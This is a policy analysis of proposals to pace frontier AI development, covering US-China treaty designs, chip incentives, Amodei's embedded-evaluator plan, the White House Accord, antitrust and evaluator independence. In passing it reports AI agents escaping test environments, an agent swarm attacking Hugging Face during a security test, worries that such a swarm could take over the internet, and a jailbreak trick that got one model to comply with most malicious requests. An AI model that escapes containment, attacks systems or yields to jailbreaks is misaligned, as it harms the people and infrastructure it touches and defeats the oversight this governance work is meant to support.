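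To discourage either country from leaving, Plan A includes the chip-disabling switches and third-country data centres that MIRI left out of its draft. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed.

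If these safeguards failed, the deal would have left both countries with more hardware for a renewed race. Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's designers, concludes that building more data centres during the deal makes sense only if the destruction and verification are both reliable and hidden projects are concerning enough to justify moving quickly. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether the destruction would work.

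Kokotajlo and colleagues think China would accept mainly because it is behind. It shares some of the American worries about AI, and an enforced tie would be better for it than losing. By the same logic, China would have less reason to sign if it caught up first.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that China would see it this way. Its leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a consortium that exposed their research, constrained their armed forces and weakened the Communist Party. He adds that verification cannot produce a deal if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. This objection is serious because inspections good enough to resolve mistrust can also make the sovereignty problem worse. In the example above, if foreign inspections lowered an equal deal's value to China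 from 60 to 30, China would refuse it even under throttling.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the scenario leaves the choice of which training practices to ban largely to bargaining power. A practice would be banned only if a majority of nations, weighted by their influence, considered it unsafe. Plan A is detailed about how each side would monitor the other, but much vaguer about how they would settle a disagreement over where to set the ceiling. This matters a great deal for stringency because the ceiling is supposed to move.

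### Rewards for joining

Most other countries have no lead to protect and little chance of winning a race, so the two rivals could attract them to an agreement by offering things they need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes advanced chips as the reward. Its model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons can still get help with civilian nuclear energy.

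Each country would first require its own developers to notify the government before large training runs, protect their models against theft, accept audits of their data centres and share safety test results. An International AI Agency would then check that each country was enforcing these requirements properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import state-of-the-art chips. To enforce the agreement, governments would first give each chip an identity number and keep a register. Later they would track chips from owner to owner, carry out random audits and add security features to the chips.

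Belfield thinks exporters could enforce this more easily than nuclear controls. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Exporters could therefore offer members access to chips as an incentive to join, similar to the trade penalties that economists have proposed for countries outside a climate club.

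Belfield's agreement would probably attract many members, partly because it asks for much less than MIRI's agreement or Plan A. Regulators would give extra scrutiny to training runs above a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, and would raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few models. There is no fixed cap, so a member could keep training larger models as long as it regulated them. Belfield acknowledges that the idea would be less useful if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers do without large numbers of advanced chips.

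Direct access to chips should appeal most to states with money and electricity but no advanced chip industry. A second Carnegie Endowment analysis (May 2025) recommends offering better terms to partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to strike deals with geopolitical swing states. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the United States could lift that requirement for countries that join an agreement. Exporters would earn money from these sales, but they would lose some control over the chips, and buyers might pass them on to China.

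China would want chips too, but supplying them would be much worse for the United States. After Trump allowed sales of H200s, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million, nearly twice the country's estimated stock of frontier chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests pegging the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, so that the American advantage stays fixed. Negotiators could use the peg as a reward, allowing better chips as China accepted more limits. But each improvement would also help China train the models the agreement was meant to restrain.

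Supervised compute would be safer to give. A country would use chips in a monitored data centre, as MIRI proposes for outsiders, and the supplier could cut off access if the country broke the rules. This might satisfy a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals or companies. It would appeal less to one that wants to be independent of the United States and China, because it would still depend on the supplier for access.

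Countries with little money or electricity might care more about a share of the profits. Plan A offers other members access to the new AI systems, data centres on their territory and part of the wealth that AI creates, in return for following rules over which they had little say. If the economy grew as it does in the scenario, the United States and China could easily afford this. The smaller countries would still have to trust them to pay years later, when the two powers no longer needed anyone's cooperation. A data centre on a country's own territory is better security than a promise, because the host could threaten to close it.

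### What the two governments have agreed so far

Talks between the two governments have concentrated on accidents and weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) treats this agreement as a starting point for further cooperation. AI was also on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, named weaponization and runaway AI as the risks the leaders should address.

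Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a plan for a bilateral dialogue on AI and an "incident line" for AI emergencies (The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, 2026). A dialogue gives officials a place to negotiate limits but does not commit them to any. An incident line could help one government warn the other about an escaped model, or explain that a cyberattack was an accident. It would not restrict the training run that produced the model, and a government could still hide an incident by not calling.

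In November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen on human control of military decisions. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could comply while training models of any size. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a foreign government can rarely see whether an officer or a computer made a decision.

These steps could make a later agreement on compute easier, and they are close to the opening stages of the gradual path that Scher and colleagues describe. But neither government has had to give up anything important in the race, and China's response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests that the next step would be much harder. Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development while tightening export controls, so that democracies would keep the largest possible lead. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering, which is roughly what Goldstein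 and Salib would expect from a government asked to accept second place.

Some Chinese officials and advisers may also distrust arms control itself. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes its writer telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

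### Whether the threat would wear out

Export controls may encourage China to build a chip industry that would make the controls ineffective. Chinese officials say American restrictions are speeding up the country's drive for self-reliance. On the American side, Just Security similarly warns that banning chips designed to comply with the export rules may be counterproductive if it drives independent Chinese manufacturing. In the example above, where the chance of disaster stays at 10%, China prefers an equal deal to a throttled race only while it thinks its chance of leading is below about 53%. If its own factories raised its estimate above that level, the threat would stop working.

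*The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, offers some support for this view. It argues that letting Chinese developers use American chips in offshore data centres drew their business away from Chinese chipmakers. Barring the developers from those data centres would presumably send some of that business back.

The usual reply is that China would build its own chips anyway. GZERO Media notes that China depends on American chips, as the smuggling shows, yet already invests heavily in replacing them. Continued sales might slow that effort a little, but they would also give Chinese developers more compute. Even if China solved its chip shortage within a few years, the solution might come too late to matter, given how fast AI is improving. The same column that defends offshore access also cites a Reuters report that tighter American controls had noticeably slowed Chinese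 progress within weeks.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend extending the American lead because this would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in international negotiations. They also want work on verification technology and diplomacy to start now, although they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

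The objection and the reply can both be right if controls hurt China now but help its chipmakers later. A threat would then be most useful in the next few years, and more useful before the United States carried it out, since controls already in force give Chinese companies the strongest reason to buy domestic chips. This timing is a problem for Plan A, whose agreement comes in 2029. By then American leaders may be more afraid of AI and so more willing to accept equal terms, but China may have enough chips of its own to refuse.

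## The case for starting with companies and democracies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to start without waiting for a deal with China, beginning with a measure that any company can take by itself. He would then add other companies in democratic countries and include China as far as possible. His plan would require far less than MIRI's treaty, but companies have already begun to carry out parts of it.

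### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of better AI (recursive self-improvement), and it might soon advance faster than people could learn to control it. The second was a July 2026 incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

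In the first step, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes Amodei's promise of desks, access badges and company laptops. He gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable evaluator.

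In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes how a checkpoint might work. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified alignment tests before continuing. According to the firm, Amodei also suggested that companies could limit the amount of training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

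In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Until then, Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

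Amodei opposes a complete halt. He argues that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so extra time would have helped little. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A useful test of whether his measures are strict enough is whether they would gain that much time.

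### Why checking comes first

Amodei calls embedding evaluators in companies the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. This also avoids a legal problem, because a company can invite evaluators in without making an agreement with its competitors.

A made-up example shows how much checking can achieve. Suppose a company values an outcome in which it and its main rival both slow down at 60, and one in which both race at 40. If it slows down while the rival races, the outcome is worth only 10, and if it races while the rival slows down, 50. The company thinks the rival will keep a promise to slow down with probability p. It does better by slowing down too if

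60p + 10(1 − p) > 50p + 40(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 75%. Evaluators in the rival's offices could provide that much confidence.

But if racing ahead of a slower rival is worth 70 instead of 50, the company does better by racing at every value of p. Evaluators then help only if cheating has consequences, such as a fine or a rival that speeds up when it finds out.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that the AI industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering.

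Amodei accepts part of this argument. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes his view that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method, because it also covers the unwilling ones. But passing laws takes time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

### What Anthropic has bound itself to

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators when Amodei published the essay, without requiring other companies to do the same. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same commitment within a day.

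In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and may lengthen it.

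Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

These measures would delay superintelligence by much less than a year or two. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact numbers depend on an uncertain forecast,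 but the previous AI model would remain available under any forecast.

Neither the waiting period nor the delay limits the size of a training run. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by only about 20% in six weeks.

Outsiders also have trouble checking even these modest steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run. The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and the company decides what belongs in those categories. There is some independent reason to believe the delay was real, because Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator with enough access might be able to check the 14-day rule by seeing which model the researchers were using and for what purpose.

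### The staff letter of July 2026

Before Amodei proposed his three steps, he and many others in the industry had asked for an international mechanism. On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

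They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, but they worried that nobody could organise a slowdown if the world suddenly needed one, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules so that someone can verify a slowdown and hold every company to it at the same time.

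Support for the employee open letter varied widely between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff as listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). He notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. These differences matter for a voluntary slowdown because a single company that keeps racing can make it too hard for the others to keep to the slowdown.

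The signatories also disagreed about how to begin. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to start with, a sequence closer to MIRI's than to Amodei's. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for understating the danger. The letter attracted so many signatures partly because it left open when to slow down, by how much, and who would decide.

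According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump then rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The companies got a voluntary agreement instead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended but did not sign.

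The Accord's signatories include the best-known American developers, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. Those three, along with Google and Meta, which did sign, held most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A new developer could therefore rent large amounts of compute from companies outside the Accord.

The one-page text describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking other systems.
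2. An internal team to make sure that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the other three.

Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements between companies and the American government, examines the pact's wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. He finds the firmer "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

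The signatories made one other commitment that is stronger than Martin's reading suggests. At the end of the document, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they say of the controls and audits that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". It is still unclear what they are committed to. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites critics who note that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and sets no consequences for a breach.

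The Accord sets no compute limit and does not mention pacing. A company could comply fully while making its next training run ten times as large as its last. Some of the provisions require little change from the companies, because they had already taken similar measures voluntarily. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the Accord with the pledges that President Biden obtained in 2023 and considers the use of outside experts the main advance.

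The people involved disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord is consistent with both views, since it says that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

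### Companies that chose how much to accept

The European Union let companies choose between levels of commitment. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most capable models.

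By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Letting xAI choose among the chapters kept it committed to the one that matters most for dangerous models. If the Commission had insisted on all three, xAI might have accepted the other two or refused everything, as Meta did. The option was relatively safe to offer because the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Meta still has to meet its legal duties and show in some other way that it does, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. The Accord has no such law to support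 it, so a company that refuses to sign avoids all of the Accord's obligations.

An earlier set of pledges included companies from more countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that identified intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The promise was strict as written, but each company set its own risk thresholds.

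The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks the following month, so 8 of the 20 signatories, including Zhipu, had still not published one, which was the easiest part of what they had agreed to do.

The attack on Hugging Face tested a similar promise at OpenAI. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in the company's safety policy, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. According to Holland & Knight, it temporarily paused some kinds of training and work on its next model, but it did not say whether its policy required the pause. A company can avoid that question when it both sets the threshold and decides whether it has been crossed.

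### Antitrust law

Amodei's second step could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that a safety justification would then probably fail. The companies would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable than if they agreed to slow down together. Existing laws that protect joint research would only partly protect them.

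A compute cap agreed between companies would probably be especially risky, because it would directly limit how much each company could train. That is a problem for a voluntary approach, because a numerical cap is also much easier to check than a promise to be careful.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) reads Amodei's essay as a request for an antitrust waiver. Amodei himself wrote that the government could mediate or at least enable the discussions. Sacks replied that the companies wanted to "form a cartel". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

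Townhall argues that safety rules could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition, because a large company can easily pay the fixed cost of audits while a startup cannot. It also complains that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, which would make companies pay more of the cost when their products cause harm. Amodei answered the point about liability in November. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with an AI law should not protect companies from liability for harm, and that states should be free to go further than the federal government in most areas.

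The cartel objection is much stronger against a private agreement than against a law. If Congress set a cap, companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with each other, and officials could exempt smaller developers or set the threshold too high to affect them. A law would also cover companies that did not want to slow down. But large companies could still lobby for rules that suited them.

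Trump's signature on the Accord may have made talks between companies a little safer legally. Martin thinks it could be read as a signal that federal antitrust officials would not challenge the talks. But that signal would not protect the companies from private lawsuits or from enforcement by a later administration.

### Whether anyone could enforce the promises

Breaking a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. If a company breaks a public commitment, the commission can argue that the company deceived the public.

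Legal action would be easier with a precise promise than with the Accord. A company that announced a 14-day wait and started after three days would have said something plainly false, but one with weak internal controls could argue that it considered them robust, or that it had only said what companies "should" do. The possibility of legal action therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The commission would also have to choose to act against companies whose self-policing the president had just praised.

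Mehta thinks companies have other reasons to keep their word. They need the public to trust their products, and many of their employees worry about the risks. Martin is less optimistic, because neither the Accord nor Amodei's essay changes the commercial incentive to race. Companies would have to move money, staff and computing power from making models more useful to making them safer, and he expects this only if safety failures cost more than slowing down. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, and much of its cash is committed to infrastructure, so it has little room to give up revenue.

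Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against the most cynical view. But the company could choose when to delay and for how long, so the delay is only weak evidence about whether it would honour a limit that came at a bad time.

### What the evaluators get to see

Embedded evaluators can make a pledge credible only if they can find out when a company breaks it. By the end of November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised. He thinks giving that access is difficult even for a company with good intentions, because it has intellectual property to protect.

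METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of access. Using internal data, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with research. It also said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated this acceleration, which an outsider without access could hardly have shown. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

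Such a redaction is a serious problem for a pacing agreement, because a rival company deciding whether to stay slow would have to rely on METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence. That might be enough if all the companies trusted the evaluator, but Sacks says METR is too closely connected with Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. The American Conservative makes a similar charge about METR's funding, and also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

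METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that METR doesn't simply protect the company. But the general concern about evaluators' independence remains, because a company can choose its evaluator, decide what the evaluator may publish and, as with Accenture, pay for the work. A government or a group of rival companies could make these choices instead. Competitors would probably find either more credible, though a company would have more reason to hide its secrets from evaluators its rivals had chosen.

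### Rivals who have promised nothing

Most of the companies in Amodei's second step would be American, and together they would have a large share of the world's compute. They could start without China, and their restraint would affect many of the largest training runs. Chinese developers could still continue, so the American companies would have to decide how much of their lead they could safely give up.

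ChinaTalk estimates that the United States leads China by six to seven months. A six-week delay is well within that lead, but a delay of one to two years would exceed it, even if Chinese progress slowed too. Amodei proposes keeping the lead by other means. Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that Amodei wants Congress to pass, and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

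Those controls make the third step harder. According to Romero, China called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei welcomes the new incident line and wants more cooperation on safety, but unlike Goldstein and Salib, he would keep the export controls throughout. China has little reason to accept those terms unless it fears the technology more than it fears falling behind.

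## The case for exchanging warnings, or for no limits at all

A government that rejects every cap might still want to know what its rival is about to build. Some writers therefore look for an agreement that would let both countries keep racing with fewer surprises. Many officials in Washington and Beijing go further and oppose any joint limit.

### Declaring large training runs in advance

In August 2026, War on the Rocks, an online journal about national security, examined an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs before starting them. Any run above a set compute threshold would need a declaration and monitoring, but its size would not be limited. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for instance, OpenAI could still have trained GPT-6 Astra with about 10^27 FLOP, but China would have known beforehand.

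National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A technical office run by both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and could request access to a site if something looked wrong. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would happen next.

Exchanging warnings is less demanding than a cap because neither country has to give up a model it wants to train. Scher and colleagues also propose that the two countries notify each other of large training runs, but only as a step towards a halt.

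Both governments would still lose some secrecy under the agreement. To confirm that nobody had made an undeclared run, inspectors would need roughly the same access as they would need to enforce a cap at the same level. They might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres do national security work. War on the Rocks adds that a rival could store the records and use better AI to extract more from them later.

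According to War on the Rocks, exchanging warnings makes sense for both sides if both expect to continue developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency response to a surprise could outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

Suppose each government is equally likely to surprise the other with a secret training run. The one that does gains 10, and the other loses 30 because it has to respond in a hurry. Each government's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10. If declarations prevent surprises but each side loses 5 because monitoring exposes some of its secrets, both do better by signing.

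Now suppose that a country can win the race permanently by surprise, and that the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. If the leading country has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 without declarations and −5 with them, so it refuses to sign. The country behind expects −60 without declarations, so it would sign. Better monitoring cannot solve this problem, because the leader wants to keep the advantage that monitoring would remove.

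Advance warning would also do little to stop a developer from losing control of its own model. A rival that knew about a training run could prepare, complain or make threats, but the agreement would let the run go ahead. The proposal therefore suits people who mainly fear what the other country will do with AI.

### President Trump's argument for winning

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for slower development, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said the government could add guardrails, but that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. He also thought winning would help deal with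 the risks.

Trump became more dismissive the next day, calling the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Huang's conference audience heard live, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* reports that Altman and Amodei appealed for international cooperation around the UN General Assembly later that month, and that Trump rejected such cooperation in his speech there.

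Some of his allies take the risks more seriously but still oppose a halt. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but thought losing the lead to China would threaten national security. David Sacks told the companies they could slow down without anyone's permission. That is true, but it does not help a company that would slow down only if its competitors did too.

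Trump's argument depends heavily on what the winner of the race gets. If the first country to build a certain kind of AI could dominate everyone else permanently, coming second might be worse than taking a considerable risk of an accident. If rivals can catch up within a year or so, the winner gets only a temporary advantage and the race continues. Anthropic, which also wants the United States to stay ahead, takes the second view and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

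### Keeping a lead instead of agreeing limits

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, four months before Amodei's essay on pacing, makes a longer case for a democratic lead. It argues that the countries that build the most capable systems will shape the rules for using them. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do much of that work instead. It could also find weaknesses in another country's infrastructure. If a Chinese company had built a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use the model's hacking abilities.

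Anthropic also argues that safety would suffer if Chinese companies were only just behind, because American companies would feel more pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments might be afraid to regulate them. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

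To widen the lead, Anthropic would restrict China's access to computing power. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, so an advantage in chips should grow over time. Anthropic recommends much the same controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation that Amodei later put in his essay.

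Anthropic describes two possible outcomes in 2028. If the United States takes these steps, its models would be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies would have time to set rules. If it does not, Chinese models would be only a few months behind, and China would gain ground by adopting AI quickly and selling it cheaply abroad.

The current lead is well short of the first outcome. In May, American officials estimated that DeepSeek's latest model was about eight months behind, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks*. Mint's *America versus China* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only 4.4 months behind the best closed American ones. The two figures measure slightly different things, but both suggest that Anthropic's plan requires the United States to widen its lead over China.

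Anthropic supports safety talks and thinks they will go best when the United States has a large advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* takes a similar position. It accepts that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate against dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons, but it says that China sees talks as a way to get technology. It therefore recommends restricting talks to safety while tightening export controls.

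The country with the biggest lead may also have the least interest in a deal. A large lead would give American negotiators more to threaten and more to offer, but it would also tempt the United States to finish the race alone. Anthropic's argument is strongest if American leaders decide beforehand what they would use the lead for. Amodei's later proposal partly does this, since he would use some of the lead to slow development.

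### The Chinese charge that pacing preserves American dominance

The Chinese government treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 14 September that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper good global governance of AI (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to the state-backed newspaper Global Times (cited in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

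A Global Times editorial made the accusation in more detail. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes it as saying that Amodei's real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reports that the editorial accused him of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. It cited his proposals on chips, distillation and the theft of model weights as evidence.

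Amodei had openly said that he wanted to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang says that seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow China down is contradictory. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies whose models are free to download, so it would profit from restrictions on them.

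China may also have a simpler reason to refuse. The Brussels Times argues that China is catching up in AI and adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States, so a ceiling now would stop it just as its advantages began to matter.

The charge is fair against a plan that slows everyone while keeping chips from China. It is much weaker against Plan A, which would put both countries under the same ceiling. But another Chinese commentator, Ma Jihua, told Qi that no company would really slow down, because each wants to keep going while the others slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small counterexample.

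### Three different reasons to refuse a limit

People who oppose a joint limit often mix three claims: that a limit is undesirable, that it is desirable but the rival would cheat, and that it is desirable but governments could not negotiate it in time. Each claim supports refusing a deal today, but different evidence would count against each.

Trump thinks a limit is undesirable partly because he believes the dangers are exaggerated. Serious accidents would count against this view. The Indian Express blames the recent escapes by AI agents on badly designed test environments, so a sceptic could reply that better engineering will fix the problem. That reply will be much harder to defend if such incidents become more harmful even as companies improve their safeguards.

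Chinese critics oppose a limit because they think it would lock in American dominance. An American offer of equal terms, including on chips, would test how much this objection matters to them. If China refused those terms too, it must have another objection, such as the loss of sovereignty that Friedman expects its leaders to resist.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations comes closer to the claim about cheating. The Standard quotes his view that China's willingness "to make and abide by" strong international commitments on AI safety is low. But refusing to make a commitment is different from breaking one, and a country that refuses to sign may be more honest than one that signs and cheats.

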